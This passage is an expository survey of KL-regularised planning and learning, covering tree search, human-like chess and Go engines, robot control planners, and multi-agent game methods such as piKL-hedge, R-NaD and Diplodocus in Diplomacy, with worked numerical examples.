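The penalty is the forward KL, with the reference policy as its first argument. The solution is the one derived earlier for that direction, π(a) = β_N π_ref(a) / (Λ − Q(a)), under which poor actions lose probability slowly. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines that win 60% and 40% of the time. The search keeps sampling the worse machine, whose share of the visits shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

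A forward penalty alone would let the policy adopt a good action that the reference never takes. In tree search this rarely happens, because the prior also determines which actions get tried. An action with a prior of zero gets no exploration bonus, so the search doesn't try it unless untried actions start with a higher estimated value than the best action found so far.

The reference can stay fixed or move, depending on how the designer uses the search. AlphaZero trains its network to match the share of search visits each move receives, then uses the updated network as the prior for the next search, so its reference moves, as in mirror descent. The reference stays fixed if the prior is a frozen model of human play.

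### Solving the problem exactly

Since the optimal policy has a formula, a program can compute it from the Q-values instead of using the visit shares. Grill and colleagues expected this to help most in short searches. When the search finds a promising action, the formula raises its probability immediately, while the visit shares need many more simulations to reflect the change. In the example, C has about 1 visit in 113 when the search first tries it, but the exact solution already gives it a probability of 89%. Visit shares are also coarse when there are few visits, and the network can learn little from them about actions that the search never tried.

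They tested the idea in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned model of its environment. The modified program used the exact policy as its training target and to choose actions, both in the game and within the tree. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, but only about as well with roughly 24 or more. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target. At 50, a small remaining gain came from sampling the exact policy inside the tree, where deeper positions still have few visits.

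Frankston and Howard extend the idea to the whole tree. Their method, RMCTS, divides the simulations at each position in proportion to the prior, then works from the leaves back to the root, computing the exact policy and its value at every position. In one of their examples, going left ends the game with a score of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. With uniform priors and 1,003 simulations, the exact policy at the second choice puts almost all its probability on the 2, so going right is worth about 1.98 and has a probability of 98.4% under the root policy. Averaging the two scores under the prior would give going right a value of −0.5.

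Because the prior fixes the shape of the tree in advance, RMCTS can evaluate all positions at the same depth in one batch. It is often more than 40 times faster than ordinary MCTS when searching from one position, and about 3 times faster when searching from many at once. However, it can't redirect simulations toward moves that turn out well. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations each, it lost to ordinary MCTS by an average of 4 discs. With 512 simulations, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took 0.18 seconds per game, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MCTS. Training with RMCTS produced networks of the same quality in about a third of the time.

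Other recent planners use the reverse KL, whose solution is exponential tilting. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) describes GumbelMCTS, a widely used variant that selects actions from the tilted prior. GumbelMCTS's equivalent of β eventually falls as 1/N, faster than AlphaZero's 1/√N. Frankston and Howard suspect that tilting penalises the least favoured actions too much, but they haven't tested this.

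Oren and colleagues use the tilted policy to run a search in parallel. AlphaZero's selection rule is deterministic, so several simulations started together would all follow the same path. With a random policy, the simulations can sample different paths independently. Their method flattens the policy to make the paths more varied, reweights the results to correct for this, and merges duplicates so that repeated evaluations don't count as new evidence. The method matched or beat the usual parallel methods in chess, Go, simulated robot control and a puzzle game played by a language model.

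The link to regularisation also helps designers invent new selection rules. In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) starts from an exploration bonus that has no prior, finds the penalty whose derivative gives that bonus, and replaces the penalty with the matching divergence from a prior. Differentiating that divergence gives a new selection rule. Weichart applied this method to a bonus that accounts for how much an action's results vary, and the new rules matched or beat their standard counterparts on several benchmarks without extra computation.

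### A human model as the prior

AlphaZero uses its prior to make the search efficient. Jacob and colleagues used a human imitation model as the prior instead, because they wanted strong, human-like play. For chess, they tested the Maia networks for ratings of around 1100, 1500 and 1900, each on players at that level. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 from 2015 and 2016. Each search used 50 playouts, and the imitation network supplied both the prior and the values.

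The table shows how often the top choice matched the human move, and how often the program with search beat the same network without it. Each win rate comes from 1,000 games, with draws counting as half a win.

| c | Maia 1100 match | Maia 1500 match | Maia 1900 match | Go match | Maia 1900 wins | Go wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
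| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% |

Weaker regularisation improved both prediction of human moves and playing strength, down to a point. With c = 1, the 1900 model won 92.2% of its games and still predicted human moves better than it did without search. Below that, strength kept rising but prediction got worse.

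The formula suggests why. Suppose the prior gives two moves equal probability, and the search values one of them 0.1 higher on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. After 50 playouts, the optimal policy plays the higher-valued move about 53% of the time with c = 5 and about 76% with c = 0.5. A human might not notice so small a difference, and with so few playouts it may not be real. The best c was 5 for the two weaker groups and 2 for the 1900 group, which fits the idea that stronger players respond to smaller differences.

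Search also helped more when people had longer to think. For the 1900 model, the gain in matching human moves rose from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to about 2.2 in fifteen-minute games with extra time per move, although the second figure has a standard error of about 0.6. Search predicted the whole distribution of human moves better too. To measure this, Jacob and colleagues used the exact solution of Grill and colleagues, because visit shares can give zero probability to a move that a person played.

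The gains in accuracy are small, at most 1.1 points in the table. The human prior contributes far more. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) found that Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, matched at most 46% of human moves. One version matched 40% whether the players were rated 1100 or 1900. The win rates also need some caution, because the opponent was the raw network sampling moves from its own probabilities. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people.

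### Later human-like chess engines

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Their program, Allie, learned from 91 million online games to predict a player's move, thinking time and result. It searches longer where a person would think longer, with an average of 50 simulations per move. Search raised its match with human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the benefit appeared at ratings of 2300 and above on Elo, the standard scale of chess strength.

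Search affected strength much more than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared Allie's performance with its opponents' ratings in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The average gap was 127 points without search, 80 with a fixed amount of search and 49 with an adaptive amount. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search and 2528 with adaptive search. Search is therefore more useful for building a well-matched opponent than the accuracy figures suggest.

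Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) have since exceeded that accuracy through better imitation. Their model Maia-3, described in *Chessformer*, matches 57.1% of human moves on Allie's test positions without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. They did not report whether search would improve it further.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) gives a partial answer by combining the two differently. It takes the 16 most likely moves according to a frozen Maia-3, evaluates them with the Stockfish engine, and trains a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the evaluations. The network therefore learns from data how far people follow the search, whereas MCTS applies one formula with a chosen c.

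Matilda reduced the prediction error (the average negative log-probability of the human move) by about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2800, 4.3% at 2800 to 2900 and 21.9% above 3000. Part of the reduction comes from extra training data and slower games, which Maia-3 had not trained on. In a smaller experiment, Carlson trained two versions on identical data, with and without the engine's evaluations, and the evaluations alone reduced the error by 9.6% above 3000. They helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. In Go, a similar comparison found a gain of about 2% for professionals and almost none for amateurs.

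These results are consistent with Jacob and colleagues' finding that search matters more for stronger players. It remains unclear whether search helps predict ordinary players, because Matilda had no engine evaluations for players rated below 2500. The modest gains that Jacob and colleagues found at ratings of 1100 and 1500 may be partly due to weaknesses in the early Maia models.

### Planners with adaptive priors

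Robot control has continuous actions, so a planner can't list every action and count visits. A common alternative, *model predictive path integral* control (MPPI), samples many short action sequences and simulates them in a model of the environment. It weights each sequence by an exponential of its return, fits a bell curve to the best ones and repeats. The robot carries out the first action and plans again. In recent systems, a learned policy supplies some of the sequences, and a learned value function estimates the return after they end.

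A weakness of this arrangement is that the value function is trained mostly on actions the planner takes, because the planner collects the experience. If the policy prefers other actions, the planner relies on value estimates based on little data.

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner as the reference. Its method, PO-MPC, trains the policy to maximise return minus β KL(π‖planner). Two earlier systems, TD-MPC2 and BMPC, sit at opposite ends of the range of β. TD-MPC2 has β = 0 and leaves the planner out of the policy update, while BMPC corresponds to an infinite β and trains the policy only to imitate the planner.

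Rerunning the planner for every training example would be slow, and the stored plans come from older versions of the system. Serra-Gomez and colleagues therefore train another network to track the planner's recent behaviour and use this adaptive prior as the reference.

On seven simulated dog and humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2 scored 886, while BMPC and PO-MPC at three intermediate values of β (0.1, 1 and 9) all scored between 936 and 940. On a harder set of humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2 scored 255, BMPC scored 590, and PO-MPC scored 532, 723 and 744 at the same three values of β. The confidence intervals for these averages are wide and overlap, but some gains on individual tasks are clear. At β = 1, PO-MPC scored 363 on balance, 733 on slide and 326 on stair, while BMPC scored 87, 314 and 81.

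The better direction of the KL for training the adaptive prior depended on the task. Fitting the prior to stored plans with the forward KL made it broader, which helped on the stair task, where exploration is important, while the reverse KL made it narrower, which suited the balance task. The best β also varied between tasks, and Serra-Gomez and colleagues suggest learning it during training, as soft actor-critic does with its entropy coefficient.

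## What does the penalty do when several players learn at once?

In the problems so far, the environment mostly stayed the same while the agent learned. When several players learn at once, each player's best action depends on what the others do, which keeps changing as they learn. Without a penalty, two competing learners can cycle through strategies forever. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference makes their play settle, but it also changes where it settles.

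In *matching pennies*, the standard example, two players secretly choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. The game is *zero-sum*, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing policy alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both players to flip fair coins, because the opponent can exploit a player who favours one side. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also guarantees the best possible result against a worst-case opponent.

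### Fictitious play and hedge

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. The table shows two such players in matching pennies. Both start with heads, and an indifferent player repeats their previous choice.

| Rounds | Matcher plays | Opponent plays | Matcher's share of heads so far | Opponent's share of heads so far |
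|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 100% | 100% |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | 100% | 33% |
| 4–7 | Tails | Tails | 43% | 14% |
| 8–13 | Tails | Heads | 23% | 54% |
| 14–21 | Heads | Heads | 52% | 71% |
| 22–31 | Heads | Tails | 68% | 48% |
| 32–43 | Tails | Tails | 49% | 35% |
| 44–57 | Tails | Heads | 37% | 51% |

Current play cycles through the same four combinations, and each run lasts longer than the one before. The averages swing less and less, and by round 1,000 they stay within about 3 percentage points of 50%. So only the averages approach the equilibrium. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that, in a game with several moves, a player can play the average policy by picking one past policy at random before the game and following it to the end.

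*Hedge* responds less abruptly. It plays each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/κ), where Q(a) is the average payoff that action a would have earned in past rounds and κ is a temperature that falls over time. In games, *regret* usually means the payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the payoff the player earned. If κ falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, Hedge's average regret goes to zero whatever the opponents do.

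In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both players means their average strategies are close to equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the best response to the opponent's average strategy earns at most ε more per round than the player did. The players' actual earnings sum to zero, so the two best responses together earn at most 2ε per round, compared with zero at an exact equilibrium.

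Hedge's current play may still not settle. Perolat, Munos and colleagues proved this for a continuous-time version in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020). In zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, play keeps returning close to where it started, even when the game has many moves and hidden information. This is a problem for agents that use neural networks, because averaging the policies of many past networks is difficult.

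### The piKL-hedge rule

Jacob and colleagues added a KL penalty to hedge and called the result *piKL-hedge*, short for policy-regularised hedge. In each round, a player uses the policy

π(a) ∝ exp[ ( Q(a) + β ln π_ref(a) ) / ( κ + β ) ]

samples an action from it, observes what the others played, and updates the average payoff of every action. With a fixed step size η, the temperature after t rounds is κ = 1/(ηt).

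The rule exactly solves the one-step problem of maximising the average past payoff, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, plus κ times the policy's entropy. The derivation follows the same steps as for the two-term update. Early on, κ is large and the policy is close to random. As κ falls, the policy approaches the exponential tilting of the reference by the average payoffs.

Several older methods are special cases. Suppose the opponent played tails in round 1, so heads would have earned the matcher −1 and tails 1. The table shows how often the matcher plays heads in round 2.

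| β | κ | Reference | Policy proportional to | Heads in round 2 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% heads | exp[(Q + β ln π_ref)/(κ + β)] | 36% | piKL-hedge |
| 0 | 1 | None | exp(Q/κ) | 12% | Hedge |
| 0 | → 0 | None | All probability on the highest Q | 0% | Fictitious play |
| 1 | 0 | 70% heads | π_ref exp(Q/β) | 24% | Smoothed fictitious play toward the reference |
| 1 | 1 | Uniform | exp[Q/(κ + β)] | 27% | Entropy-regularised hedge |

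The method in the last row leads to a *quantal response equilibrium*, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe imperfect players. Each player chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(payoff/β), given that everyone else does the same, so players make large mistakes less often than small ones. For example, suppose the matcher wins 3 instead of 1 when both choose heads. At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads a third of the time. At the quantal response equilibrium for β = 1, the opponent plays heads 31% of the time, but the matcher plays heads 47% of the time because of the larger prize. piKL-hedge generalises this idea by using a human imitation model as the reference, so the probabilities also depend on which actions people tend to choose.

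### What the penalty guarantees

Jacob and colleagues proved that a player's average policy stays within a certain distance of the reference, in a game with any number of players:

KL(average policy ‖ π_ref) ≤ ( D + average regret ) / β

Here D is the range of the player's payoffs, and regret is measured on payoffs minus the penalty. Had the player used the reference throughout, it would have incurred no penalty and received at most D less per round. Its average penalty is therefore at most D plus its average regret. Since the regret term vanishes over time, the limit on average divergence is D/β. This bound is often loose. In matching pennies with β = 1 and a reference of 70% heads for both players, the bound is 2 nats, but neither player ends up more than about 0.08 nats from the reference.

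Regret on the penalised payoffs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds because, as with a single agent, small errors in the average payoffs add very little regret. Jacob and colleagues proved this for small step sizes. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the result to any fixed step size. Over 1,000 rounds of matching pennies with β = 1 and η = 1, their upper bound on total regret is about 4, compared with about 26 when β is close to zero, even at the best step size.

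The most useful result concerns current play. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that when both players in a two-player zero-sum game use piKL-hedge, their current policies converge to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. Nobody has to average past policies. The proof has to deal with the fact that each player sees only the opponent's sampled actions, but the continuous-time analysis by Perolat and colleagues shows the main idea. Let D_t be the sum, over both players, of the KL divergence from the equilibrium policy to the current one. Without a penalty, D_t stays constant in a game like matching pennies, so play circles the equilibrium at a fixed distance. With the penalty,

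dD_t/dt ≤ −β D_t

so the distance shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βt), and the circle becomes an inward spiral.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) use a similar penalty in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. In their setting, two policies each hold a conversation, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its conversation. This game is useful when preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, because no single reward can represent them. Lang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty toward a reference model gives the game a unique equilibrium, and that self-play with mirror descent converges to it.

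### Where play settles

The policies converge to an equilibrium of the penalised game, which can be some way from an equilibrium of the original one. In matching pennies with β = 1 and a reference of 70% heads, let p be the matcher's probability of heads and q the opponent's. Each player tilts the reference by the payoffs, so

ln( p/(1−p) ) = ln(0.7/0.3) + (4q − 2)

ln( q/(1−q) ) = ln(0.7/0.3) − (4p − 2)

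The solution is p ≈ 0.71 and q ≈ 0.51. Because the matcher favours heads, the opponent has a reason to play tails, which almost exactly offsets the reference's pull toward heads. The matcher then has little to gain from leaving the reference.

An outsider not subject to the penalty could exploit this by always playing tails against the matcher, winning about 0.41 per round. *Exploitability* is the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each role half the time. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, and here it is 0.21. At β = 0.1 the policies move to about 52% and 48% heads, and exploitability falls to 0.04.

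Jacob and colleagues proved that in any two-player zero-sum game, a player can gain at most β ln(1/p_min) by deviating from the penalised equilibrium, where p_min is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any of that player's actions. This is because, by the definition of that equilibrium, switching to a single action a cannot raise the payoff by more than it raises the penalty, and the penalty for always taking a is β ln(1/π_ref(a)). When p_min is about 0.3, the limit is 1.2 at β = 1 and 0.12 at β = 0.1. If the reference rules out a good action, the limit is infinite, and the penalised equilibrium may be far from any equilibrium of the original game.

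### Moving the reference

A very small β makes the learned policy harder to exploit but slows learning. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) analysed this trade-off in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Both players in their algorithm, *magnetic mirror descent*, apply the two-term update described earlier, with penalties toward a fixed reference (the "magnet") and toward the previous policy. They proved that the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + βη per update, provided that the step size η is at most β divided by the square of the largest payoff. In matching pennies, where the largest payoff is 1, the largest allowed step is η = β. With that step, the upper bound on the divergence halves with every update at β = 1, but takes about 70 updates to halve at β = 0.1.

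The alternative is to keep β fairly large and move the reference. Perolat and colleagues proposed solving the penalised game, making its equilibrium the new reference, and repeating. For a single agent, these resets eventually remove the original reference's influence, and the policy settles on the highest-reward action. In a two-player zero-sum game, they lead to a Nash equilibrium. The table continues the matching pennies example with β = 1.

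| Penalised games solved | Matcher's heads | Opponent's heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original reference) | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 71% | 51% |
| 2 | 61% | 40% |
| 3 | 51% | 39% |
| 4 | 45% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 50% |
| 6 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 51% | 49% |

The policies spiral inward rather than heading straight for the equilibrium, but each step brings them closer to it in total. If π_k is the equilibrium of the k-th penalised game and π* is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then, summing over players,

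KL(π*‖π_k) ≤ KL(π*‖π_{k−1}) − KL(π_k‖π_{k−1})

In the first step above, the total divergence falls from 0.174 to 0.092 nats. It stops falling only when the solution to the penalised game is the reference itself. At that point the penalty has no effect on either player's best response, so the policies are also an equilibrium of the original game.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that uses this procedure, called *Regularised Nash Dynamics* or R-NaD. The program subtracts each player's penalty from their own reward and adds their opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum. It learns through self-play for a fixed number of steps, then gradually replaces the reference with its latest policy. A network cannot solve each penalised game exactly, so the proof applies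 only to the idealised procedure.

Magnetic mirror descent can also be used to seek a Nash equilibrium, either by lowering β during training or by letting the reference trail behind the current policy. Sokota and colleagues tested both versions on four small games, including Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, and the slightly larger Leduc poker. Both versions did about as well as *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) or better. CFR is a standard method for solving poker that minimises regret separately in each situation a player can recognise. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, performed best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier method related to R-NaD had needed 200,000.

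Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium. This is partly why they chose R-NaD for their system.

### Results in larger games

Stratego was a demanding test because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it attacks or is attacked. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website, which put it third in the rankings. It also won over 97% of its games against earlier programs. It used no search and learned without human games.

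*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a later program with much stronger results. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The games took place over three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses, while Ataraxos did not adapt. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then lost 38 of 40 games against it. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost.

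Ataraxos keeps its reference fixed and gradually lowers β. For moves, the reference picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. A uniform choice among all legal moves would favour scouts, which can cross many squares at once. Another reverse KL penalty, toward the policy that collected the data, limits the size of each update. The designers call coordinating regularisation strength with update size their core innovation. They use strong regularisation and large updates early in training, then weak regularisation and small updates later. The program stayed weak when β was lowered too slowly. When β was lowered too fast, the policy improved quickly at first, but then it lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

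During a game, Ataraxos samples possible identities for the hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move, and applies one more step of magnetic mirror descent to the current decision. Its search, faster simulator and different networks all contributed to its success, so the comparison with DeepNash doesn't show that lowering β works better than moving the reference.

In a more controlled comparison, Rudolph and colleagues computed exact exploitability in five games with millions of distinguishable situations, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Across 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play, CFR and R-NaD did not outperform magnetic mirror descent or ordinary PPO with an entropy bonus. Sokota and colleagues had found in 2022 that PPO did not reliably become less exploitable with training, but they used default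 settings. Rudolph and colleagues point out that good settings for these games use more entropy regularisation than is usual for a single agent. In practice, the strength of the penalty and the size of the updates seem to matter more than a proof of exact convergence.

As with a single agent, a uniform reference works poorly when most actions are bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a running average of the policy's own network weights as the reference. As the policy's probability of choosing a bad action falls, so does the reference's, and β can stay constant. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, this did about as well as a uniform reference with a declining β. The moving reference did better when players could also forfeit, which is always worse than playing. The gap widened when players had to steer across a grid to make each choice and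 forfeited if they missed. Training with the moving reference converged within 2 million steps, whereas training with the uniform reference and a linear schedule for β made almost no progress for the first 7 million.

The averaged network was also usually less exploitable than the latest one. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) found a similar advantage in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their program for this real-time strategy game beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it consistently played better with averaged weights than with its latest ones. Averaging weights takes little compute and approximates the policy averaging in fictitious play, though the two are not equivalent.

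### Games with several equilibria

With more than two players, or when players can gain by cooperating, the penalty still limits divergence from the reference, but the players are no longer guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Hedge then leads only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. There may also be several equilibria, and an agent that has learned one can do badly with partners who follow another.

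Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. If the reference policy puts 70% probability on the right and β = 1, the penalised game has only one equilibrium, in which both drivers choose the right about 81% of the time. At β = 0.1, there is also an equilibrium in which both almost always drive on the left. In such games, the reference can determine which convention the players adopt if the penalty is strong enough.

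## Why use a model of human behaviour as the reference?

Designers use an imitation model of people as the reference when an agent must perform a task well and also cooperate with people or predict them. An agent trained by self-play can become skilful, but its habits may work only with copies of itself. Imitation gives an agent human habits, but also human mistakes. If the agent maximises reward with a KL penalty toward an imitation model, it can correct the mistakes while keeping most of the habits.

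### Conventions

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the game's value against any opponent, but it has no such guarantee when players need to cooperate. There may be many good ways to cooperate, and people use only a few of them. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained. Jacob and colleagues mention the four-way stop, where a self-driving car has to follow human custom about who goes first, instead of a rule that would work among copies of itself.

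The game in which two drivers each earn 1 for choosing the same side of the road can stand for any choice between two conventions. Suppose people choose the first convention 90% of the time, and both players use an accurate imitation model as their reference. If both follow the human convention with probability p, then at equilibrium

ln( p/(1−p) ) = ln 9 + (2p − 1)/β

| β | Plays the human convention | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff with a person |
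|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.1, first equilibrium | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.1, second equilibrium | 0.04% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The second equilibrium exists only when β is below about 0.18, and you can't tell from its payoff in self-play how badly it does with people. At β = 0.1, two learners who start alike and adjust gradually reach it if they initially choose the human convention less than about 36% of the time. A strong penalty prevents this, but it also makes the agent copy some of the variation in human play, which lowers its payoff with a person from 0.90 to 0.87.

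### Why not just imitate?

An imitation model follows human conventions by design, but it is often weaker than the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues note that Go programs trained only to imitate top players had not passed the middle of the expert range on online servers. Their results for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, suggest one reason. The two players see each other's cards but not their own, and together they can score up to 25 points. The human games in the training data averaged 15.9 points. Two copies of the imitation model averaged only 8.8 when they sampled their moves from its probabilities, but 19.7 when they always chose the most likely move. Much of the weakness therefore came from occasionally sampling a bad move, which is harmful because three mistakes reduce the score to zero. Some of it came from bad moves that people made often enough for the model to prefer them.

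Another option is to start from the imitation model and train by self-play without a penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in Diplomacy with an agent called DNVI, whose predictions of human moves got worse as training went on. Jacob and colleagues found that a variant of DNVI predicted 37.8% of human orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA, a similar agent that learned from scratch. Starting from human play helps, but without a penalty, nothing keeps the agent close to human play when self-play rewards different moves.

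### Regularised planning in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a good test because players need both skill and allies. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and a player can rarely win without this help. In the *no-press* version players cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their orders. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of these squares for all players. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

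A unit averages about 26 legal orders, so a player with ten units has more than 100 trillion combinations. Jacob and colleagues therefore used an imitation network to propose up to 30 likely actions for each player, and a value network to estimate the results. Their regularised version of hedge, piKL-hedge, then computed a policy for every player on that turn.

They tested different values of β by playing one planning agent against six copies of the imitation model.

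| β | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

At β = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model, and Jacob and colleagues report that its score improved by a factor of 1.4. At β = 0.001, it scored higher than planning without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better.

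In chess and Go, weakening the penalty kept making the agent stronger within the range tested. Here the score peaked at an intermediate penalty strength, probably because the result of an action depends on what six other players do, and unregularised planning predicts human-like players badly. The advantage depends on who the other players are, however. In a mixed pool that included other planning agents, the regularised agent scored 32.9% and a similar agent without a penalty scored 31.3%, with standard errors of 0.7 points.

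### Assuming that others are more human

A single β determines both how closely the agent expects others to follow human habits and how closely it follows them itself. Bakhtin and colleagues separated the two in a method called *DiL-piKL*, short for distributional lambda piKL (lambda is their name for β). In every round of planning, each simulated player draws a β from a fixed set and uses the policy for that value. A player with a high β plays much like the imitation model, while one with a low β departs from it whenever another action is better. After planning, the agent plays the policy for a low β. The other players don't know the agent's β, so their simulated behaviour still reflects the whole range.

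If half of all players in the two-convention game have β = 1 and half have β = 0.1, the second convention is no longer an equilibrium, because the strongly regularised players choose the human convention often enough to make it the better choice for everyone. A player with β = 0.1 then follows the human convention almost all the time and earns 0.90 when playing with a person. The agent gets the benefit of a weak penalty without the risk of settling on the wrong convention.

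Bakhtin and colleagues built this planner into self-play training. On each turn, it computed policies for all seven players, and training moved the policy and value networks toward its results. The human reference stayed fixed throughout. They trained two versions of the agent, Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low trained with β values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. During games, both versions drew other players' β from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1 and used 0.0001 for their own moves. On the first turn they used larger values, which made their openings more varied and more human-like.

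They entered both versions in a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. DORA also took part, along with BRBot, an agent trained to do as well as possible against the imitation model. The table ranks the agents among the 43 participants with at least five games. The Elo ratings account for opponents' strength and the country each player was assigned.

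| Player | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The tournament is good evidence that Diplodocus plays at expert level in this group and that an agent trained by self-play from scratch does not. DORA, the self-play agent, had been superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in games with six people it scored slightly less than an equal share.

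Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed sharply about Diplodocus-Low, which two thought very strong or exceptional and the third thought very weak, but each expert saw different games and only seven per agent. Their criticisms of DORA were more consistent. It started fights with too many neighbours at once, and one expert noted that it did not allow for players who would rather take revenge than make their best move.

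### Best response to an imitation model

BRBot represents the main rival approach, which treats the imitation model as a fixed partner or opponent and trains a *best response* to it with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the imitation model were perfect, this approach would be ideal and would need no penalty, because the agent would follow human conventions wherever they increased its reward.

Real imitation models have flaws that a best response learns to exploit. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that people are less likely to play very bad moves than the imitation model predicts, so a best response is trained against too many blunders. This also distorts its estimates of long-term value, for example in positions where a player can hold a defensive line only by playing accurately. The agent can also learn unusual actions that happen to draw a helpful response from the imitation model but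 would only puzzle a person. This may explain the experts' main complaint about BRBot, that it kept supporting other players' units in ways that made no sense.

A larger test with other agents separated the two approaches more clearly. Both versions of Diplodocus scored 28% or 29% and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of about 1 point. However, five of the eight agents in the test used DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus was playing with the kind of partners it had trained with. BRBot's sixth place among people suggests that a best response to an imitation model is a respectable method, and that the penalty has a smaller advantage over this method than over self-play from scratch.

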